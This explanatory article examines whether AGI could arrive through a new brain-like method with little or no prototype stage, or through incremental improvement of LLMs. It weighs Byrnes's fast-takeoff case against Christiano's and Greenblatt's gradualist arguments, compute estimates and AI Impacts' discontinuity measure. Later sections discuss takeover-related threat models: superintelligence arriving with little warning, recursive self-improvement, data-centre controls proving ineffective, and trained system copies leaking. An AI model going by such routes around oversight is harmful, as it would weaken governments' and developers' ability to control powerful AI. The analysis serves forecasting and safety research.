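# Fast and incremental routes to artificial general intelligence: could a breakthrough skip the prototype stage?

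## What the two sides claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, including learning new work unaided. Researchers who expect it disagree about how it will arrive. Some think it will come from a new method modelled on human thinking, and that this method will go from unimpressive to human level or beyond without any useful versions in between. Others expect a long series of improvements to the systems people already use, or think any new method will have to pass through weak early versions before it can do much.

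### Terms

An everyday picture of AGI is a capable new colleague who can move from accounts to purchasing and learn the new job by reading, asking and practising. There is little agreement beyond that picture, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Under one well-known test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine qualifies when it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) sets a much higher bar, which is that AI can write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. The definition matters for this subject because a system that one author calls AGI may be only a prototype to another.

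Today's leading AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, are built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections change during training. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming tasks.

LLMs form a paradigm, meaning a family of AI methods that share a basic design and way of learning. Petrol and electric cars are separate paradigms in this sense, and a carmaker can improve a petrol engine for decades without ending up with an electric motor. Scaling means improving a model within a paradigm by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with much the same design. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to Transformer's *Scaling works.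 These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

A prototype stage is the period when people use weak but working versions of a technology and those versions visibly improve. Mobile phones had a long one. Early models were heavy and expensive, and their batteries ran down quickly, but people bought them, and anyone could see them getting better.

### Two questions that often merge

People arguing about how AGI will be developed tend to conflate whether the method will be new with whether progress will be sudden. These questions are independent, so their answers can combine in four ways.

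| | Gradual progress | Sudden or sharply faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing method** | Each generation of LLMs does somewhat more than the last, up to AGI and past it | LLMs do more and more of the research that improves LLMs, and years of progress fit into months |
| **New method** | A new kind of system starts weak, finds small uses and improves in public | A new kind of system stays obscure until shortly before it overtakes people |

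OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is prominent among those who think existing methods will reach AGI gradually. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. The same statement calls models that write out their reasoning before answering a "new paradigm". Those models are LLMs with additional training, so under the definition above they belong to the existing method. People who argue about whether AGI needs a new paradigm sometimes disagree only about how large a change counts as one.

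Progress with an existing method can also speed up sharply. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) attributes progress mainly to growing computing power and expects the present pace to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *AI 2027* presents a similar view. As Byrnes describes it, the scenario has the world changing radically over months, after an amount of research that would take people millions of working years. Both forecasts keep the prototype stage, because every LLM along the way works and does a job, even if only inside the company that built it. OpenAI's statement and Pachocki's essay can therefore both be right, since a series of modest steps may still happen very quickly.

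The world model, a system that learns how its surroundings behave so that it can predict the results of an action, is the best current example of a new method that improves gradually. If AGI comes from world models, its prototype stage has begun. World models already help to train self-driving cars. Google's Genie 3 turns a typed description into a scene that an AI agent can move around in, but only for a few minutes, and the agent can do little there beyond walking and jumping. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose versions are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

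In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue for systems built around a theory of human cognition. They predict that early AGI systems of this kind will do very badly on existing benchmarks, the standard tests the field uses to track progress. Such a method would have weak early versions, but people who follow AI through test scores would overlook them, so its progress could look much like a jump to them.

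Byrnes holds the remaining position, that AGI will arrive suddenly and through a new method. He expects LLMs to stall short of AGI and a brain-like method to replace them, because he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He estimates that getting from that method's first impressive results to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) will take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He expects the method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less. Even Byrnes allows for a small prototype stage, in which an early version might earn money in robotics.

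His position is the clearest case of the fast route, which means reaching AGI by a new method with little or no prototype stage. The incremental route, which covers the other three combinations, reaches AGI through a series of working systems, each somewhat better than the last. Some people's views don't fit neatly into either route. Among the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader expects AGI to be an LLM with extra parts added. Another agrees that an efficient learner could improve with little warning, but hopes that such systems will learn badly before they learn well.

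"Fast" here means skipping stages, not arriving soon. A person can believe in the fast route and still expect AGI later than most believers in the incremental one. Byrnes, on the fast side, guessed in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, and added that nobody really knows. OpenAI, on the incremental side, expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years.

### How to measure a jump

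"Sudden" and "gradual" are imprecise terms. OpenAI announced that it now expected continuous progress, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied with *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI asked what the company meant by continuous progress and called its message about the pace of development confusing.

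The most useful yardstick comes from a research project on the future of AI. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have needed to produce the same improvement:

size in years = gain from the single advance ÷ usual gain per year before it

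AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. As a hypothetical example, if the best chess programs had been gaining 40 rating points a year and a new one added 200 at once, the discontinuity would be five years. AI Impacts found a real discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007, in the ratings that the Swedish computer chess association SSDF gives to chess programs. It usually calls a discontinuity large only at around ten years, and it considers jumps of that size rare.

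The method requires judgement about how to extend the old trend and which measure to use. Extending the trend as a straight line or as a rising curve gives jumps of different sizes. Measures that start from zero don't give a meaningful jump size. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Because the earlier rate was zero, that one scooter represented infinitely many years of progress. The first AGI will be a discontinuity in the number of AGIs in the same trivial sense. AI Impacts therefore excludes such cases and looks for jumps in broader measures with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

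Progress that is smooth on the right measure can still feel like a jump to the people living through it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. It earns a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15 and transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the rate of improvement is the same. Whether a breakthrough could skip the prototype stage therefore depends on both the trend line and whether the systems lower on it were good enough for anyone to use and learn from.

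### Before AGI and after it

People in this debate call the transition to very powerful AI a "takeoff", and a very quick one a "hard" takeoff. The term "hard takeoff" is ambiguous, and Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, tries to resolve this by separating the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes AI development as a series of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a jump to extremely capable ones. Its *Explosive aftermath* describes a first highly capable system that appears by whatever path, after which AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence. The wiki calls the first scenario a discontinuity *to* AGI and the second a discontinuity *from* AGI.

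AGI could emerge suddenly without improving rapidly afterward, or the reverse. LLMs might reach AGI by small steps and then improve themselves very quickly. Or a breakthrough might produce AGI from almost nothing, and progress might then stall near human level for years, though Byrnes thinks this unlikely. Whether a breakthrough could skip the prototype stage is a question about how AGI emerges. Much of the best-known writing on runaway AI is about what happens afterward, because it starts from a machine that already does AI research as well as people do. A good argument that such a machine would improve quickly is not evidence about how it came to exist. Byrnes treats the two questions separately, and expects a very sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement.

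### How the dispute arose

Hopes for a machine modelled on the brain are nearly as old as AI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that learns from experience by adjusting the strength of the connections between its units. The New York Times reported that it was the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. By 1971 most of the field had turned to writing rules by hand. Researchers in the 1970s, for example, asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

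Neural networks became prominent again around 2012, when researchers learned to train them with massive amounts of data and computing power, and today's LLMs descend from them. The method behind LLMs was therefore once new and inspired by the brain, and it existed only in weak versions for about half a century.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, in an article on nanotechnology and security, and left open whether such systems would imitate the brain. The researchers who later revived the phrase mostly had human-like thinking in mind. They felt that AI had shrunk to solving one narrow problem at a time, and they wanted to return to machines that learn and reason as people do. They planned a book with the working title "Real AI", but its editor, Ben Goertzel, thought that too controversial, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence"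 instead, according to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss with coining the term in 2002. Voss still considers a design based on cognition the most direct path to AGI.

The argument about speed took its modern form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which inventions build on one another over decades or centuries and no single moment stands out. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, reaching superintelligence would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Interest in using the brain as a blueprint has not been limited to one side. Hanson, the gradualist, was the one who expected the first AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, and the book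 of their debate has several chapters on such copies.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist case in 2018. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across many, and favours the latter because a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. On that basis, Christiano forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. At the time of a long exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

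The success of LLMs then moved most of the field towards the incremental view. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. But some dissenters are well funded. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies that scaling LLMs will reach human level, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models. David Silver, who led work at Google DeepMind on systems that learn by trial and error, raised a similar sum in April 2026 for a company that aims to build superintelligence without imitating human data. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. These researchers can hold such views without expecting a sudden jump, because doubts about LLMs are a reason to seek a new method but not evidence that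 it would skip the prototype stage.

### Why the route matters

Astral Codex Ten points out that if AI becomes powerful gradually, the change will be obvious before it is dangerous. Researchers can study and test prototypes slightly below human level, and governments have time to act. The drawback is that no one is in charge, and the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states. If powerful AI arrives suddenly, the conventional view may still be that it is thirty years away on the day it appears. Safety methods would have to be ready in advance, without trial and error, but whoever built the first system would have far more control over what happened next.

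OpenAI at first expected AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated weak systems as practice for that moment and initially withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It later came to expect gradual progress, so it adopted a policy of releasing systems step by step to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

That policy works only to the extent that the systems people can test resemble later ones. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but not definitive for later models. Byrnes sees a much wider gap, because he expects a brain-like system to keep learning after its makers have tested it. It could fail at a task during the test and later work out how to do it. Years of practice on LLMs would then be poor preparation, and he wants safety work on brain-like AI to begin while the method still looks irrelevant.

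## The theoretical case for a sudden jump

Byrnes made the most developed recent case for the fast route in *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, and defended it again in 2026. He starts from the human brain. It already does everything AGI would have to do, it grows from a fairly short set of genetic instructions, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes infers that a compact and very powerful way of learning has yet to be discovered, and that AI will change abruptly when someone finds it.

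### A simple core of intelligence

The argument begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts in a random state, like an untrained neural network, and learns from experience to see, use language and reason. He thinks human intelligence comes from this algorithm, helped by a few deeper structures.

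Another argument, based on the size of the genome, doesn't require the cortex to be so uniform. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer memory, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so it can only carry a recipe for a brain that then learns most of what it knows. Byrnes argues that such a short recipe must be fairly simple.

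He then points to the versatility of the human brain. It evolved on the African savannah, and people later used the same design, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets. A person can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without any further evolution. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to be just as versatile. By contrast, he thinks LLM researchers would prepare a model to run a restaurant by gathering the emails and files of successful owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, neither of which human owners have ever needed. One commenter replied that the difference hardly matters if the preparation is quick and cheap. Byrnes agreed, but said that often it isn't, and that sometimes the data doesn't exist.

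Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs lack it. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, but the theories contradict one another and their simulations are toy models. If one theory were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does whatever a cortex does. He takes the absence of such a program as a sign that the central idea is still missing.

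A short recipe can still take a long time to work out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that much of a modern LLM also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey but which took many years of research to find. He also thinks the brain is a good deal more complicated than an LLM. Another commenter suggests that the brain might rely on, say, twenty separate ideas, which would easily fit in the genome. Each might be hard to find and might make an AI somewhat smarter. Evolution proceeds by small changes that spread because they help at the time, so each of the twenty should have been useful before the rest were in place. Researchers who rediscovered only a few of them would then have a weak but working prototype.

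Another participant in the discussion defended Byrnes with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder ones, but someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. People who copy the brain could be in the same position. The analogy holds only if they are copying a finished design. Researchers who invent a brain-like method and test each idea as they go are more like the original engineers.

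The core may also not be missing. One commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter notes that several differently designed networks now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind LLMs, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than scale. Someone else replied that the networks' shared limit could just as well come from a flaw in the whole approach. Nobody can settle this while the workings of the cortex remain unknown. This is a problem for Byrnes's argument, which depends on the cortex doing something that today's networks don't.

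### Why there would be no useful prototypes

Even a simple method could have a long prototype stage, so Byrnes needs a further argument for why this one wouldn't. That argument depends on how LLMs get their abilities, which is mainly through imitation learning. They learn from examples of human writing to continue text as people would. This makes even an early LLM somewhat useful, because a rough copy of human writing contains human knowledge, but it also limits LLMs to roughly what people already know.

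Byrnes says people don't learn this way. Someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand will usually say "huh?" and try to make sense of it, rather than start repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language have created one, as the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language did, but Byrnes expects that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar.

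A brain-like system would therefore get no head start. Until it had worked out language and much else for itself, it would be worse than an ordinary chatbot at nearly everything people pay for. Byrnes thinks that little work would remain by then. He can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also have kept the system from becoming useful. Once it understood the world about as well as a person, its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make many copies that pool what they learn. He compares this progress to that of the game-playing program AlphaZero, for which reaching the level of a skilled human was most of the work.

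His estimates of 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years are both based on this argument. At the top of both ranges, fifteen people would work for two years. At the low end, a single training run would take the method first to usefulness and then to superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

Part of the suddenness comes from Byrnes's definition of a "relevant" method, which is one that people use widely for intellectual work or that many believe will soon lead to AGI. He adds that a new method will struggle for attention until it does things LLMs can't. A brain-like program that could hold a clumsy conversation would have been a sensation in 2015, but hardly anyone would notice it today. Such a program could improve for years and still be "seemingly irrelevant" in his sense. He compares its likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI with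 a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts. His argument therefore allows for a long series of laboratory prototypes, but not for a period in which outsiders find them useful. The jump might be much smaller for specialists in the method.

This also explains his answer to people who expect brain-like systems to learn badly before they learn well. Byrnes agrees that they will, but he denies that the bad versions will impress anyone and thinks very little research may separate them from the good ones. The commenter with the twenty ideas replied that reaching a first rough AGI may well take a lot of work, but that this is no reason to think the rest will take only a little. AI Impacts raises a related difficulty for the view that AGI can't exist in a functional but inferior form. If an ideal AGI would be far smarter than a person, then people are themselves an example of an inferior form that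 works.

Greenblatt mainly objects that developers could combine the new method with imitation. Nearly every approach to AI allows some mixture of imitation and trial and error, and companies that want early returns would have good reason to use both. Human brains may not imitate the way LLMs do, but he suspects they would perform better if someone could modify them to learn from as many good examples as an LLM does. Imitation could also make a half-finished brain-like system useful early, so progress would be smoother.

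Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. If a surgeon could install a module that made a bright person reflexively repeat whatever she heard others say, he thinks it would hinder her understanding. He added that a mixture no better than an LLM wouldn't count against him, because his claim covers only the progress from doing things LLMs can't to superintelligence. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another, whether one calls this imitation or prediction, and that the important question is whether developers can find some use for the huge store of human examples. Greenblatt's argument is stronger on this point, because Byrnes shows only that one crude way of adding imitation might fail, and he would need to show that every way does.

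### The computing claim

Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming graphics chip could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. This claim is separate from the one about research effort, and we can test it with some arithmetic.

One commenter puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming chip in early 2023, performs a little under 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a round 10¹⁴:

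3 × 10²³ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 95 years

Training could take months only if the brain does far less computation than the commenter supposes. Byrnes had already argued for a low figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from a study by Joe Carlsmith, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

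One of Carlsmith's methods is to count the signals that cross the connections between neurons and allow between 1 and 100 operations for each. Byrnes uses lower estimates for the number of connections and the firing rate, and allows one operation per signal, which gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations a second. He then divides this by perhaps 100, because a program has to carry out the brain's method but needn't imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them.

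In December 2025 he added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, home computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough for people to play the games. A perfectly faithful imitation, written years later, strained a machine running at 3 gigahertz, which is 120 times as fast. The example shows that a factor of 100 is possible, but it can't show that the brain offers one. Byrnes himself says that he gives the figure without justification, and a great deal depends on it:

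| Estimate of the brain's computation | Operations a second | Time for one gaming chip to do 20 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 200 years |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 20 years |
| Byrnes, after the further cut | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 1 to 10 weeks |

A chip that only matches the brain's speed would take as long to train as a person takes to grow up. Only the bottom row gives training times like the ones Byrnes describes. However, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Elsewhere he says that the new method will need 1,000 times less computation than was used to train LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. One gaming chip would take more than six years to do that many. Ten data-centre chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would take around three weeks. Ten such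 chips are still cheap by the industry's standards and very hard for a government to track, so his wider argument can hold even if a single gaming chip isn't enough.

An AGI needs enough memory as well as speed. The AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that training one would take around 1,000 chips because of memory. Byrnes at first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would easily fit in a gaming computer. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit is well above the 16 gigabytes he had assumed the computer would have, but he kept his estimate of a 75% chance that a single gaming computer can run a human-level AGI at human speed.

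The date that estimate applies to may matter more. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes an algorithm about three years after the way to build a highly capable AGI has become widely known. A sudden jump depends on the first version, which could need far more compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that researchers will make the method efficient early on, while it still looks irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of work could shorten. Greenblatt expects the opposite order. He thinks that, more than a year before a gaming chip is enough, someone will use a huge cluster to train an inefficient version that can already automate large parts of AI research. Greenblatt's order seems more likely if a big company has the method, because it will have the cluster, and Byrnes's if the method belongs to a university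 group that has to use the machines it already has.

### Why nobody has found it yet

If such a powerful method existed and were simple, one might expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, and concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. But he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, whose thickest part is nearer the hands. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians often find a proof elegant after taking decades to discover it. Similarly, researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

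These examples show that clever people can miss simple ideas for a long time, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Suitcase design never attracted the billions of dollars a year that AI does, and the wheeled suitcase didn't transform the world in the year it appeared. The mathematical examples are closer, since many able people worked on those problems, but a learning algorithm can work partially, while a proof has to be complete.

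AI Impacts examined an older and more general version of the argument, which it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people may discover it in very few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also valuable, each step will be a large advance. Intelligence might be such a technology, since it evolved relatively quickly and some people can imagine that the mental moves needed to play the board game Go are nearly all that most intellectual work requires. But deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, may already be the one algorithm, in which case the remaining work is mostly building enough hardware rather than finding a new method.

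AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. It would change its mind if it had a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, or evidence that very simple inventions do tend to cause jumps, which earlier searches overlooked. Byrnes's account of the cortex is an attempt to show that intelligence is this simple. His handful of examples is only slight evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

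### What could limit the pace

Byrnes also challenges the gradualists to explain what would keep progress smooth. There would have to be a bottleneck that let the new method do impressive things but kept it from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work. A gradualist can argue that developers will have used up any single ingredient, such as speed or scale, before they reach human level. But this can't be true of every ingredient, and Byrnes doesn't see what the bottleneck would be. If researchers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly make sense once they understood the outline.

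Greenblatt suggests efficiency as the kind of bottleneck Byrnes asks for. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. Closing that gap would take time, and in the meantime progress would depend on how quickly companies could get more chips. He thinks the neuroscience literature could make everything come together at once, but considers this unlikely. The twenty hard ideas would be another bottleneck. With half of them, researchers might have an AGI that is extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker.

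In the same exchange, Byrnes asked Greenblatt what people had done to make LLMs more efficient. He later gave his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Apart from the transformer itself and the discovery of good settings for it, he thinks better learning algorithms have made LLMs no more than about ten times as efficient since 2018. Many people believe instead that LLM algorithms have improved through a long run of small advances. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, which compounds to more than a thousandfold over seven years. Byrnes thinks this picture is misleading. He attributes the rest of the gain mostly to better training data and to careful fitting of software to hardware, which can't continue for ever.

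As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop. He suggests, as one plausible breakdown, that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, better algorithms for five, fitting the software to the machine for two and a half, and better data for eight.

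If Byrnes is right, researchers who take up a new kind of algorithm get close to its best performance fairly soon, with no long tail of improvements left to find. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he attributes any long tail that LLMs did have to their dependence on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share. He has never trained an LLM and doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence. The comparison also supports his case only if the first brain-like system to work at all is already near its best. If it starts 1,000 times short, as Greenblatt imagines, the history of a different method is no guide to how quickly researchers would close the gap.

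Data centres built for LLMs might shorten the prototype stage by reducing the time needed to scale up a new method. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) notes that the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly on scaling up. A company with a promising new method in 2030 could give it enough computing power for a brain-sized model almost immediately. However, the post predicts that companies will ignore new methods for as long as scaling LLMs still works, then try several that already exist. It expects progress to continue at much the same rate from where LLMs stopped, without a jump.

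Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or their equivalent takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. This scenario is narrower than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years, so the 3% doesn't apply to Byrnes's whole argument. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress arrives before AI can fully automate AI research, and he thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility. He also counts the enormous investment in AI as modest evidence for gradual progress, by about two to one, because people who believed in gradual progress had more reason to expect that investment.

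### Voss's version

Peter Voss is much more specific than Byrnes about how and when AGI will arrive. In *The Secret is Out*, he describes a system meant to learn and run on a single off-the-shelf computer, and eventually to learn any cognitive task that an educated person could learn to do remotely. Like Byrnes, he thinks evolution made people intelligent with fairly simple mechanisms, such as matching and completing patterns, generalising and remembering. His 12-person team teaches the system much as one would teach a child, with exercises for each stage of development. He says it has reached the language and reasoning level of a three- or four-year-old after less than ten person-years of effort and no spending on cloud computing, and that the team is now working towards the level of a five-year-old.

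Voss promises adult-level AGI within 18 to 24 months, provided that about 50 more people join. He wrote this a little over a year after the company returned to AGI work in late 2024. If the new staff had arrived at once, the deadline would fall roughly between mid-2027 and early 2028, and every month without them pushes it back. A team of 62 working for that long would put in 93 to 124 person-years, three to four times Byrnes's maximum for the final stretch. Voss says no fundamental problem remains, only engineering. The roadmap reports the child-like abilities without giving test results that an outsider could check.

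His project fits the fast route less well than its timetable suggests. Voss published an outline of the design in 2002 and had a prototype giving demonstrations around 2019. A commercial version, with many hand-written rules for call centres, has brought in more than $100 million. The project has therefore had a prototype stage of two decades, with paying customers. The remaining plan is also a series of steps, from one childhood age to the next, and selected companies would use the system before the public does. If it works, outsiders may be astonished, but the people who built it will have seen it develop gradually.

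### If Byrnes is right

The most direct consequence would be very little warning. Byrnes expects that superintelligence may arrive before anyone has put the new method to general use, even inside the organisation that develops it. If the method needs few chips, its developers are under little pressure to earn money quickly. Engineers who could turn the current version into a product could instead make the next one much better. The world would then look much as it does today, with better LLMs, until shortly before superintelligence arrived. Developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks that would require one group to have a long lead and keep its algorithms secret, and would delay superintelligence by months at best.

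Safety researchers could use the new systems for help, but Byrnes expects that by the time a brain-like AI can contribute to safety research, inventing superintelligence will be much easier for it. Until then, the brain is the closest thing to the future system that anyone can examine, which is why he studies it.

Controls on large data centres would also become much less effective. Many proposals for governing AI rely on the fact that only a few companies can afford to train the leading models. Under Byrnes's assumptions, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where all the big data centres were and what they were running, because the important research would happen in small, openly published experiments. He considers the chance of governments regulating those experiments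 too small to be worth discussing. Campaigns against LLMs could backfire, because researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies of the campaigners.

The lack of warning follows from Byrnes's claim about research effort, and the weakness of data-centre controls follows mainly from his claim about computing power. Someone who accepts the claim about research effort but rejects the one about computing power would expect a sudden jump inside one of a few large companies, where a government could at least find the machines. Byrnes doubts that finding them would help for long. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that even if only a few closely watched companies could train an AGI, copies of the trained system would leak sooner or later, and that adapting a copy takes far less computing power than training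 the original.

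## The theoretical case for gradual progress

Gradualists argue that a less valuable version of a technology usually arrives before a very valuable one, because the lesser version is easier to build and still profitable. This is the central argument of Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Eliezer Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage comments on the essay, along with Christiano's one-line summary of each point.

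### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano argues that before anyone has an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. Astral Codex Ten gives the common-sense version, that "slightly less cool versions of cool things are still pretty cool". If Christiano is right, the world will already be changing quickly when the extremely intelligent AI arrives.

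The argument depends on investors' incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because six months of enormous profits would repay them. An earlier investor would have had the same reason to build something weaker still, and so on back to systems that barely pay for themselves, with no wide gap between one system and the next.

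In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano based his case for gradual progress on two beliefs: that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers had few competitors because the first aeroplane was worth very little, and by the time aircraft mattered, an industry was improving them. The more people have searched a field, the more confident Christiano is that no easy trick remains in it.

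That confidence should be lower for methods that take as much computation to test as a human brain performs in a lifetime. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Until recently, few researchers could afford to test such methods.

Generality might be an exception to the argument. Perhaps an AI has to be able to learn almost anything before it becomes very useful, and that ability arrives all at once. Christiano replies that if generality is so helpful, designers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general system would be a poor one. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but thinks it doesn't show that the next stage would take years, because once the poor system excited people, its developers could give it 100 times as much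 computing power.

Ryan Greenblatt, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go skill for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add four to eight standard deviations, and the best human player is only about four and a half above the median player. But Greenblatt expects general AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. A hundredfold increase would then add 2.4, enough to lift a median performer into roughly the top 1%. Yudkowsky's worry is realistic if AGI improves with computation as AlphaZero did, but much less so if Greenblatt's forecast is right.

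Yudkowsky concedes that the investment argument would work if there were no sharp bends in the technology, in the intelligence it produces, or in what that intelligence can achieve in the world. He doubts that any of the three is that smooth. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't be 95% as intelligent as one built on all 20. And an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. He challenges gradualists to name a firm that anticipated nearly everything Jeff Bezos did and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

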